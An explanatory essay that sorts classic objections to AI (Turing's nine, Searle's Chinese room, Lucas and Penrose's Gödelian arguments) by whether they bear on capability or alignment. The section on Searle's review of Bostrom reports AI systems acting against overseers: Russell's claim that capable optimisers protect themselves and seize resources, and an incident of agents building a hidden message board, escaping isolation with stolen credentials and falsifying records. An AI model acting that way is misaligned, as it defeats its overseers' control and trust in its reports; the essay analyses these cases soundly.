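# How to tell which foundational objections matter for building or aligning AI

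## What a foundational objection is, and what it can bear on

A foundational objection to artificial intelligence is an argument from general principles, rather than from the record of a particular system, that AI or its alignment is impossible, unreal or unnecessary. Philosophers and mathematicians have made such arguments for about as long as electronic computers have existed. The older ones mostly concern whether a machine could think. Many newer ones concern whether anyone could make a powerful machine do what people want, or whether anyone needs to try. For people who build AI systems or worry about them, the useful question is whether accepting an objection should change what they expect from the machines.

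*Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the mathematician Alan Turing (1950), contains the best-known early list of objections to the idea that machines can think. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then answered nine objections: that thinking belongs to the immortal soul; that thinking machines would be too dreadful to contemplate; that mathematical logic sets limits on what machines can do; that machines feel nothing; that there will always be some task they cannot do; that they do only what people know how to order them to do; that the nervous system is continuous while a digital computer moves in steps; that no set of rules covers human conduct; and that people have extrasensory perception.

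These nine objections differ in kind. One is the claim that machines will never do X, where Turing's examples of X include learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. He suspected that people had generalised from the clumsy, single-purpose machines they had met. Such a claim is a prediction about what machines will be able to do, so a machine that learns from experience refutes the claim that none ever will.

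The argument from consciousness is different because it concerns an inner quality rather than performance. Turing took it from a 1949 lecture by a Professor Jefferson, who would not grant that machine equals brain until a machine wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". A machine could write excellent sonnets indefinitely without meeting that condition. Turing expected most people who argued this way to accept the imitation game eventually, since the alternative was to doubt that other people think. But Rapaport (2025) reports in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* that some people now hold that language models have passed the test and still are not intelligent.

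Another attitude is to deny that the question makes sense. Turing thought "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he called intelligence an "emotional concept" and held that whether a machine thinks depends as much on us as on the machine. We can't predict anything about machines from that view alone.

Turing guessed that people who objected on mathematical grounds would mostly accept his imitation game as a basis for discussion, while those who objected on theological grounds, or because they dreaded the idea of thinking machines, would probably not care about any criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the empirical question of whether machines can play the game well from the conceptual question of whether playing it well would show that they think. Much confusion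 comes from answering one question with an argument about the other.

### Capability, alignment or neither

Capability is what a system can do, judged by its performance on tasks. Alignment is making a system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. A system can easily have either without the other. For example, a highly capable system may pursue something its developers never wanted.

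An objection bears on capability if accepting it should change what we expect a system to be able to do, and on alignment if accepting it should change how far we expect a system to do what people intend. An objection that should change neither expectation bears on neither, but it can still be important. For example, whether a machine feels anything may matter enormously for how people ought to treat it, even if the answer doesn't change what we expect it to do.

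A famous sentence often contains more than one claim, and each should be judged separately. Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. The limit on originality bears on capability. Her sentence also sounds like a reassurance that machines will do as they are told, which bears on alignment. Turing replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency", and that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it. If he was right, machines can originate things, and we can't rely on them to do as they are told.

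Turing's "heads in the sand" objection is that the consequences of machines thinking would be dreadful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably treats it as a set of fears rather than an argument that machines cannot think, and Turing thought consolation more appropriate than refutation. As an argument against thinking machines, it therefore bears on neither building nor aligning AI. But one of the fears the encyclopedia lists is that thinking machines might come to dominate people, which is about as close as Turing's 1950 list of objections gets to alignment.

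A verdict should also state which method it covers and when it was made. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to credit the Engine with originality, so her judgment of that machine was sensible. Turing wrote that the complaint that machines show little variety of behaviour was just a way of saying that they had little storage, and until shortly before 1950 a store of even a thousand digits was very rare. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), a classification of doubts about language models, cites the 1969 work of Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. Single-layer perceptrons provably cannot represent certain functions. That result still holds, but it does not apply to networks with more layers.

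### Truth and relevance

Whether an objection is true and whether it matters are separate questions, and Turing's paper happens to contain an example of every combination.

The point about storage was true and relevant. Early machines had tiny memories, and this really did restrict what they could do.

Turing granted that the nervous system, unlike a digital computer, does not move in discrete steps, but the difference is irrelevant because the interrogator in his imitation game cannot exploit it. He compared the case with a differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer to a request for the value of π. But it could pick at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and the interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two apart.

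Telepathy would matter to Turing's test if it existed, but as far as anyone can tell, it doesn't. Turing believed the statistical evidence for it was overwhelming. A telepathic person might name the suit of a hidden card correctly 130 times in 400, while a machine guessing at random would get about 100 right, and the interrogator would spot the machine. He proposed a "telepathy-proof room" to prevent this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that telepathy has no current statistical support, so the objection fails for lack of evidence.

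The claim that machines cannot make mistakes is false. A machine can follow its program exactly and still print a false sentence, for instance by generalising from too few cases. Even if machines were infallible at arithmetic, one could still pass for human if it were programmed to make a few deliberate errors.

In a common mixed case, an objection's original conclusion fails but part of the objection still holds, often in changed form. This is the objection's surviving part. For example, Turing accepted that nobody can write down rules of conduct for every eventuality, such as red and green traffic lights coming on together. People had concluded from this that human beings are not machines. That doesn't follow, because a person may obey laws of nature without consulting a rulebook. But the premise still matters for AI, because anyone who tries to make a machine behave well by listing what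 it should do in each situation will face situations the list doesn't cover.

### Algorithms, formal systems and undecidable questions

Several foundational objections borrow their authority from mathematical logic, so a few of its terms are necessary.

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that someone could carry out mechanically, without judgement. Turing pictured a clerk with unlimited paper and a rulebook he had no authority to deviate from. A program is an algorithm in a form that a machine can run. A formal system is a set of axioms together with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Because the rules are mechanical, a program can apply them and print the theorems one by one. Results about formal systems, especially Gödel's incompleteness theorems, therefore have consequences for machines.

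The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program as input. D uses H to check whether that program halts when run on its own text, then does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts. H is therefore wrong about D, so no program can always solve the halting problem correctly.

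Logicians call a yes-or-no question of this kind undecidable, meaning that no single program can answer it correctly for every case. Many cases are still easy, since many programs obviously halt or obviously run forever. Turing pointed out that when one machine fails to answer a question, another may answer it satisfactorily. The halting theorem is a worst-case result, so it shows that some cases in a class are hard or impossible, but not how hard a given case is.

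In 2024 van Rooij and colleagues presented a proof that machine learning could not feasibly produce human-level AI. Guerzhoy explains that they actually proved, under standard assumptions about which computations are slow, that there are functions such systems cannot learn. The proof does not show that human conversation is one of those functions, as it would need to do to support their conclusion. A resemblance to a famous theorem establishes even less. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) compares its results to Gödel's only as a "historical analogy" and explicitly warns that they are not corollaries of his theorems.

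Guerzhoy's classification helps identify which limit a sceptic has in mind. The sceptic may think that no algorithm can perform the task, that algorithms can perform it only in an impractical amount of time, that a system cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data, that the system's architecture cannot represent it, or that the task is not a computation at all. On Guerzhoy's reading, many arguments that sound like claims of impossibility are really the much weaker claim about learning from data.

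Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, sets a stricter standard. Only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable, and no such argument is as widely accepted as the halting proof. That seems right, but the absence of a known proof of impossibility is no evidence that any particular method will succeed.

### The old objections in combination

Four objections in particular have outlasted the machines that first prompted them. The Chinese room is John Searle's argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. The Gödelian argument is that mathematicians can see truths no machine can prove. The frame problem is the difficulty of representing everything that stays the same when something changes. Symbol grounding is the question of how symbols inside a machine get their meaning.

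Writers still present them together. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, a 2025 essay by Smith, Smith and Stocks, begins with the record of existing systems, such as a model that made 100 correct moves in one puzzle but failed after four or five in another. Evidence like that concerns one model and may not hold for the next. The arguments in the essay's philosophical chapter are meant to apply to every computer program anyone could write. The chapter takes up all four objections, adds several more, and concludes that "they collectively constitute a powerful case" against the view that the mind is a computer.

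Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, uses the Chinese room and Gödel to argue that neural networks will not produce general intelligence at any scale, though its appendices offer replies to both arguments. *Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness* (2025) reviews both arguments together as they apply to current models. Masi (2026), in *No Consciousness?*, argues from the gap between symbols and meaning that there will be no general AI without consciousness.

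Pooling the objections is misleading because they support different conclusions. Smith and colleagues describe general AI in terms of capability, as AI that "can perform everything humans can do". But on their own account of the Chinese room, its outward behaviour might be indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The Gödelian argument is supposed to identify truths that a mathematician can reach and a machine cannot. Both arguments may count against a theory of mind, but only the Gödelian one, if it works, counts against a machine being able to do everything humans can do.

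Newer objections need the same care. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) leave the classic four aside and argue that general AI is mathematically impossible because human intelligence comes from a complex system that nobody can adequately model. Their key term is non-ergodic, which describes a process where a single history over time does not match the average over many histories. In an example they borrow from economics, each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, yet almost every player drifts towards ruin, because a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9. They reason that if human life is non-ergodic, the data a system meets in use will never match the data it learned from, so good results in training don't guarantee good results in use.

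"Guarantee nothing" is a fair claim, but it is much weaker than "will fail". People have no guarantee either when they learn from a past that will not repeat itself. To support the stronger claim, Landgrebe and Smith turn to AI's track record and criticize the benchmarks. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from a well-known programming benchmark, which found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which would make the scores too low. The audit also found signs that models had seen some answers in training, which would make the scores too high. But a bad measurement of capability does not show that the capability is missing. The lack of a guarantee arguably matters more for alignment, where people would like assurance that a system that behaved well in training will keep doing so in use.

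The four classic objections are better considered separately, because each suggests a different test. For the Chinese room, the test is whether the objection predicts any failure. For the Gödelian arguments, it is whether the theorem's conditions hold for real systems. For the frame problem, it is whether the difficulty lies in the task or in the method. For symbol grounding, it is whether a system can get the missing ingredient in another way.

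## The Chinese room: does the objection predict any failure?

To find out whether an objection matters for building or aligning AI, we can suppose it is right and write down what a machine would then fail to do. For example, "No machine will ever translate a novel well" is a prediction people can check. If nobody can name a task the machine would fail or a situation in which it would misbehave, accepting the objection shouldn't change what we expect the machine to do.

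Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, developed this idea into a method and tried it on five well-known cases. They count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including claims of impossibility. Anyone who accepts the conservation of energy, for example, predicts that every perpetual motion machine will fail. A statement is a prediction if people who believe it should expect different things to happen than people who don't.

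### Turning an argument into a prediction

Philosophers seldom write their arguments as forecasts, so the reader has to extract the predictions. Armstrong and colleagues begin by defining vague terms. One writer had predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040, which nobody can check without first establishing what would count as one. If a conclusion seems to rule nothing out, they look for a prediction in the intuitions behind it. They also look for unstated assumptions, because experts often argue past each other when they actually disagree about a premise that neither has mentioned. The philosopher may disown the resulting prediction, but Armstrong and colleagues don't consider that a fatal problem.

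An argument often predicts much less than it seems to. Bruce Edmonds, for instance, built on mathematical results known as "no free lunch" theorems to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. A program could still outperform every human being in every situation a human being will ever meet, so the result gives us almost no basis for predicting what AI will be able to do.

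The Chinese room is easy to exaggerate or water down. A critic could inflate it into "computers will never hold a conversation" and cite a chatbot as the refutation. A defender could reduce it to "programs lack something", which no event could count against, and still use it as a reason to doubt that AI will work. Armstrong and colleagues recall that Schopenhauer's list of debating tricks starts with these two, stretching an opponent's claim until it is easy to attack and shrinking one's own until it is safe. They ask for the most reasonable falsifiable version of the argument before considering whether it is true.

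### The thought experiment

*Minds, brains, and programs*, by the philosopher John Searle (1980), responds to claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger, but a program with general information about restaurants can work out that he probably didn't. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story, and that it also explained how people understand stories. Searle called this view "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

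John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with several batches of writing in Chinese, which he does not know, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a "story", another batch "questions", the symbols he returns "answers", and the rules a "program". Eventually his answers become indistinguishable from those of a native speaker. He also answers questions about stories in English, and to the people outside both sets of answers look equally good. But he understands only the English stories, even though with the Chinese ones he has done everything a computer does when it runs the program.

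The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces Searle's argument to two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program that makes any system running it understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. The argument concludes that strong AI is false.

Armstrong and colleagues list the assumptions behind the Chinese room argument, all of which rest on intuition. The argument assumes that the room preserves whatever matters about a computer's program, so that intuitions about the room are a reliable guide to programs. It also assumes that the room shuffles symbols without grasping their meaning, and that people really do grasp meanings rather than shuffling symbols in some more complicated way. Readers who don't share these intuitions have little reason to accept the conclusion, and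 Searle's standing as a philosopher can't settle the matter, since other philosophers disagree with him.

Searle thought that machines can think, because brains are machines and brains obviously think. He also allowed that people might build an artificial thinker, provided it had the same causal powers as a brain. But he denied that running the right program could ever be enough, because a program works only with syntax (the form of symbols), not semantics (their meaning). The symbol grounding question is whether a machine's symbols could get their meaning in some other way.

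### The replies and Searle's answers

According to the systems reply, Searle is only the room's processor, and the whole system, including the rulebook and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then be the entire system, and he still wouldn't know that a certain Chinese symbol means "hamburger". He also thought the reply would attribute understanding to too many things, since at some level of description his stomach processes information too, and nobody thinks it understands anything.

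One of Searle's critics, David Cole, pointed out that if someone asked the room in Chinese how tall it is and what it had for breakfast, the replies would not describe Searle or express his beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. If running the program creates any understanding, it would belong to a different mind with its own apparent history, and Searle's ignorance of Chinese would not show that this mind doesn't exist. Cole's point doesn't prove that there is another mind in the room, but it seems to expose a real gap in Searle's argument, which needs to rule one out.

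Proponents of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, and propose putting it in a robot with a television camera and working limbs. Searle pointed out that they were conceding that symbol manipulation alone is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only manipulating symbols.

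The brain-simulator reply proposes a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. It argues that if the program doesn't understand Chinese, we have no reason to think the speaker does. Searle replaced the program with a man who operates a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The man opens and closes valves according to a rulebook until the right answer comes out. Searle thought it absurd that the man, the pipes, or the two together would understand Chinese. He held that the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but lacks what matters, the brain's power to produce a mind.

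Other critics combined all of these into a robot with a simulated brain and behaviour indistinguishable from a person's. Searle agreed that it would be rational, even irresistible, to credit this robot with a mind as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would withdraw that judgement on learning that a formal program produced the behaviour. He did not suggest that the robot would make mistakes in conversation, fail at some task or ever behave differently from a person.

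### Perfect behaviour by construction

The Chinese room argument gives no reason to expect an AI to perform badly, because the thought experiment stipulates that the room's Chinese answers are excellent. Searle and his critics agree on this. If the answers were poor, it would be no surprise that nobody in the room understood Chinese, and the example would be useless against people who think that the right behaviour is enough for understanding. As Armstrong and colleagues observe, Searle sets no limit on what an AI could do.

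Who wins the argument about the systems reply therefore makes no difference to what machines will be capable of. Even if Searle's 1980 argument is completely right, it doesn't bear on alignment either. One program might behave like an honest Chinese speaker and another like a swindler, and on Searle's account neither understands anything, so learning that a machine lacks understanding doesn't tell us which of these it will resemble.

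Some people explain AI's failures by its lack of understanding. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, Bishop (2021) discusses crashes by autonomous vehicles and racist remarks by chatbots, and proposes that AI makes such errors because computers cannot understand anything at all. He connects this with what he saw as almost no progress towards machines that carry knowledge from one domain into another. These claims about capability assume that a machine without understanding will perform worse than one with it. The Chinese room doesn't support that assumption, because Searle imagines a room that answers questions as well as a native Chinese speaker without understanding Chinese.

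The premise might still be true of the machines people can build. But then the support for it has to come from how those machines perform, and their performance since 2021 has mostly been evidence against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by 2022 language models could write poems, college-level essays and computer programs, and could pass entrance exams for graduate and law schools. This range is evidence against the claim that they can't carry knowledge across domains. Either they have some understanding, or they can do all this without it.

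### Three predictions from the surrounding intuitions

In his Chinese room paper, Searle also complained about the AI research of his day. Those complaints are logically separate from the thought experiment. Armstrong and colleagues drew three predictions from the complaints and from the intuitions behind the argument.

One prediction was that "good old-fashioned AI", which relied on logic and explicit symbol manipulation, would not succeed because its proponents credited simple programs with understanding they didn't have. SHRDLU, an early program that took instructions about toy blocks, could respond sensibly to a request to pick up a big red block. Its vocabulary suggested a general grasp of colour and size, but the program had no such grasp to apply in a wider environment. Armstrong and colleagues judged the prediction correct because the field had moved away from the approach.

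When Armstrong posted the analysis online as *AI prediction case study 3*, a commenter objected that it used hindsight to read a forecast of the old approach's failure into Searle. In the commenter's account, the approach stalled because researchers struggled to write common knowledge down as explicit formal models, and the number of possible inferences from those models exploded. Searle hadn't mentioned this complexity. Armstrong replied that he had said only that Searle's argument contained predictions, not that they were good ones, and that Searle had been right about the misleading words. A reader of Armstrong's online announcement of the paper similarly suspected that Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, was among the paper's five cases only because he had turned out to be partly right.

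The hindsight objection is convincing, and Searle's own text makes it stronger. He wrote that his argument didn't depend on the details of Schank's programs and applied equally to any simulation of mental life on a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. That includes a neural network running on ordinary chips. If the Chinese room gave people a reason to expect the old symbolic programs to fail, it gave them the same reason to expect language models to fail, so they couldn't have used it to predict that symbolic programs would stall and language models would work.

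Only the objection's complaint about labels holds up. Naming a symbol "red" doesn't give a program any ability to deal with red things, so anyone who wants to know what the program can do has to test it in unfamiliar surroundings instead of reading the names of its symbols. This is useful advice about measuring capability, but it doesn't depend on the Chinese room.

Armstrong and colleagues also predicted that philosophical progress on the gap between syntax and semantics may help people design better AI. They counted this prediction as correct too, again citing the move away from symbolic programs. That seems too generous. A claim that something "may help" is very hard to refute, and abandoning one method doesn't show that philosophy helped researchers find the next. To confirm the prediction, someone would have to point to a successful design that drew on philosophers' work on meaning.

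The remaining prediction is the most interesting because it could have proved badly wrong. Suppose two otherwise equally matched teams are racing to build an AI that passes the Turing test, one by writing programs for ordinary computers and the other by building with brain tissue or something like it. If only the second team's machine can really understand, and understanding is hard to fake, the second team is more likely to win. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues thought it was too early to judge this prediction.

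The evidence now leans against the prediction. Rapaport reported that some people think language models have already passed the Turing test, and these models are programs on digital computers. By Bishop's distinction, their artificial neural networks are merely "neural inspired" rather than faithful simulations of the brain, and Searle's water pipes example shows that he wouldn't have accepted even a faithful simulation. So Searle would have placed these models with the first team. Their success doesn't quite refute the prediction, which was about evenly matched teams, because no such race has taken place. But it does cast doubt on the assumption that understanding is hard to fake. Armstrong and colleagues added that assumption because they thought it reasonable, and without it the prediction doesn't follow from Searle's views.

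### Searle's review of Bostrom

In The New York Review of Books of 9 October 2014, Searle did draw a practical conclusion. He was reviewing *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that machines much more capable than people could be catastrophic for humanity. One of Bostrom's examples is a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible, which gets rid of people because they would interfere. Searle thought there was no real danger of computers doing such a thing by themselves. His reasoning went roughly as follows:

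1. A superintelligent computer would be a machine running a program.
2. Running a program does not by itself produce consciousness.
3. Without consciousness, a machine has no real beliefs, desires or motives.
4. For a machine to turn on people of its own accord, it would need a real motive.
5. So superintelligent computers will not turn on people of their own accord.

According to COVE's summary of the review, *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)*, Searle supported the early steps by distinguishing facts that hold whatever anyone thinks from facts that depend on an observer. Human consciousness is the first kind, while a computer's addition is the second, since the "4" it prints after adding 2 and 2 means nothing until a person interprets it. Searle conceded that unconscious computers could fly planes, drive cars and win at chess, and he found it easy to imagine a conscious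 programmer sending out robots to kill people. His reassurance covered only machines that act on their own.

A machine can do this kind of harm without a real motive, even if everything Searle believed about consciousness is true. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, replied that Searle was wrong about the danger of AI, which lies in its behaviour. Self-driving cars can already hurt people, and computers that ran the whole world economy could do far more damage. Hibbard described ways this could happen without malice. For instance, a machine that seeks approval might modify the people whose approval it seeks.

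The AI researcher Stuart Russell made the point more precisely in a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks and others. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, quotes him at length in its 2015 essay *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. Russell's argument, which makes no mention of feelings, is about machines that are good at making decisions, meaning decisions that score highly on the objective their designers gave them. If the outcome depends on *n* variables and the objective mentions only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, a system that optimises the objective will often push the other variables to extreme values, because doing so doesn't lower its score. For example, a planning system might run a factory with an objective that covers output and cost but not the state of the river. If dumping waste is even slightly cheaper than treating it, the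 plan that scores highest is to dump all of it. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system will tend to protect itself and acquire resources, since both help with almost any task.

MIRI's essay adds a real case. In 2012, faulty code in Knight Capital's trading algorithms made millions of automated decisions and lost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes. The algorithms were efficient at doing something their programmers hadn't intended, without any ill will. The essay also takes up Searle's remark that Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, did not literally play chess because it wasn't conscious of anything. Someone trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush them would want to know which moves it tends to make, and would care little whether it "really" plays chess. Bostrom had said in the book that his definition of superintelligence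 takes no position on consciousness, and that true intentionality seemed irrelevant to his concerns. According to MIRI, Searle mentioned neither passage.

Häggström's *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?* shows why it wouldn't help Searle to distinguish a machine programmed to kill from one that sets out to kill on its own. Häggström grants the Chinese room for the sake of argument and uses the prefix "z-" for whatever an unconscious machine has in place of a desire or a belief. A chess program that tunes itself by playing many fast games may come to favour positions with both its rooks on the c-file, although no programmer told it to. It has then formed a z-desire, and it acts on it without being conscious. It's hard to see why a far more capable machine couldn't likewise form a z-desire to get rid of people who are in its way. Häggström also points out that Searle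 had admitted that a computer might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain, and some human brains produce very harmful behaviour.

According to MIRI's essay, nobody can rule out that a machine would need consciousness to plan well enough to be dangerous, because we don't know what consciousness does for human beings. If machines did need it, unconscious ones would be less capable and probably safer. But Searle is in a poor position to argue for this, because in the Chinese room, his most famous example, he stipulates that an unconscious program does everything a competent speaker does. He would have to give up that stipulation to claim that programs without minds will fail at difficult tasks. If he keeps it, he has to accept that they might succeed at difficult and harmful ones.

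In his review, Searle says that computers will not intentionally set out to destroy us. If "intentionally" requires consciousness, this gives nobody a reason to feel safer, because no disaster could prove him wrong. He could always say that the machines hadn't really intended it. If he means that computers will not pursue harmful courses of action without instructions, he has made a prediction about alignment, and evidence can count against it.

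*A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) describes an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents had the simple objective of maximising their score on a benchmark. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they built a hidden message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, used stolen credentials to break out onto the internet and falsified records of what they had done. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agrees with Searle that AI systems are not conscious and have no underlying motivations. He also regards controlling very capable ones as an immense challenge, which is consistent with that view.

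These replies defeat Searle's inference, but they don't show that advanced AI will be catastrophic. Knight Capital's software was far less capable than a superintelligence, and Russell's reasoning applies only where the objective leaves out something people care about and the system is capable enough for the omission to matter. How often both conditions will hold is a question about alignment that facts about consciousness don't answer. Other arguments that AI will have no dangerous drives start from different premises and need separate answers.

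### Consciousness and moral status

The Chinese room may still matter for how people should treat machines. MIRI's essay compares the case with bears. We can predict what a bear will do, and take sensible precautions, without knowing whether it is conscious, but whether it is conscious affects what we owe it. If Searle was right that no program is sufficient for a mind, then a fluent machine's reports of pain are poor evidence that it feels pain. This conclusion needs further support, because his 1980 paper was about understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support his later restatement in terms of consciousness. A being could also presumably suffer without understanding any language.

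AI companies now disagree about this in public. In January 2026 Anthropic published a document on the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, and said there that it was unsure whether Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests count morally). Suleyman replied in September that AIs are not conscious, that consciousness very likely depends on biology, and that a model trained on the suggestion that it may have rights could become impossible to control. His warning about control bears on alignment, but it depends on how such training changes a model's behaviour, and researchers could study that without first deciding whether Searle was right.

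## Gödelian arguments: do the theorem's conditions hold for real systems?

Unlike the Chinese room, the Gödelian arguments predict a specific failure. They identify a kind of sentence about whole numbers that a human mathematician can supposedly recognise as true and a given machine cannot.

Gödelian arguments rest on a theorem that nobody disputes, but it is easy to apply a theorem where its conditions fail. Pythagoras's theorem, for example, requires a flat surface, so a navigator who uses it on a triangle between three distant ports will get the wrong distance. The test for any objection that rests on a theorem is to list the theorem's conditions and check each one against the system in question.

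### What Gödel proved

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about formal systems. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, sets out their conditions in modern form. For the first incompleteness theorem, a formal system S must meet three conditions:

- A program can list the axioms of S.
- S contains enough arithmetic. A few basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers are sufficient.
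- S is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation.

Any such system is incomplete, because there is a sentence of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor refute. (Gödel himself assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser later showed that consistency is enough.)

A system that fails one of the theorem's conditions can be complete. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, proves or refutes every sentence in its language. So does the standard theory of the real numbers, which has both operations but cannot define the set of whole numbers. An inconsistent system is also complete, because it proves every sentence in its language.

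To prove the theorem, Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He then constructed a sentence G that is true exactly if S contains no proof of G. If S did contain a proof of G, that proof would have a code number, and S includes enough arithmetic to prove by calculation that this number codes a proof of G. S would then prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G, so S would be inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, it contains no proof of G, and G is true.

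The second incompleteness theorem comes from carrying out this reasoning inside S. S can prove that if S is consistent, then G is true. If S could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which we have just seen it cannot do. So a consistent S cannot prove its own consistency. Cheng points out that this theorem has an extra condition on how one writes "S is consistent" as a sentence of arithmetic. With some unusual formulations, S can prove the sentence.

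Another system may still be able to prove that S is consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, describes a sequence of systems in which no system can prove its own consistency, but the next one can. Second-order arithmetic can prove the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and third-order arithmetic can prove the consistency of second-order arithmetic. Logicians can extend the sequence indefinitely.

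### Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher J. R. Lucas published the best-known early version of the argument in 1961. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains it as follows. Suppose someone proposes a particular machine as a complete model of the human mind. The machine has a limited number of built-in assumptions and types of operation, so we can write them down as the axioms and rules of a formal system. The arithmetical claims the machine produces will then correspond to the system's theorems. The machine can't produce the system's Gödel sentence, but a human can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true. The machine is therefore not a complete model of the mind.

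The obvious reply is to add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms. Lucas answered that this creates a different machine with its own Gödel sentence, so he could repeat the argument. He claimed to have a method for refuting any specific machine proposed as a model of the mind, not that minds are better than machines at everything.

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Suppose mathematicians decide what to accept by following an algorithm. If they could know that this algorithm was sound, meaning that it yields only truths, they would also know that its Gödel sentence was true, even though the algorithm doesn't yield that sentence. So mathematicians don't follow an algorithm they could know to be sound. Penrose went further and concluded that they don't follow an algorithm at all. He proposed that consciousness arises from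 quantum processes that might take a revolution in physics to explain.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose offered a new argument that does not require anyone to inspect an algorithm and judge it sound. A mathematician supposes "I am F", where F is a formal system that proves exactly what she can establish beyond doubt. She trusts that whatever she can establish beyond doubt is true, so on her supposition everything F proves is true. Call F′ the system formed by adding "I am F" to F as an assumption. Since she is supposing that this assumption is true, F′ must also be sound, and its Gödel sentence must be true. She has now established that sentence from the supposition that she is F. But anything she can establish from that supposition is a theorem of F′, and F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. This is a contradiction, so she is not F. Since F could have been any formal system,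 he concluded that no formal system can match her.

### Fallible machines and unknown consistency

Turing answered the basic idea before Lucas published it. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he said that if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent, and that several theorems show almost exactly this. But he said those theorems don't limit how intelligent a machine may be if it doesn't claim to be infallible. A machine that sometimes guesses can assert its own Gödel sentence, although it will also assert some falsehoods. In 1950 he added that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of similar limits.

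Lucas granted that people contradict themselves, but held that their contradictions are mistakes rather than "set policies". In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could assert anything, whereas people who notice a contradiction try to remove it. This describes people fairly, but programmers can also write a program that withdraws a claim when it finds a contradiction, so his argument doesn't separate people from machines.

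A second problem is that the mathematician needs to know that the system is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* S is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and S can prove that conditional too. The human can outdo the machine only by establishing independently that S is consistent. Mathematicians have good reasons to think Peano arithmetic is consistent, but a system complex enough to model a mind would be much harder to assess. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that we might not understand such a system well enough even to write down its Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him. They might help him write the sentence down, but he would still have to know that it was true.

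Koellner illustrated the difficulty by adding the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. The resulting system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and nobody knew whether it was when he wrote in 2018.

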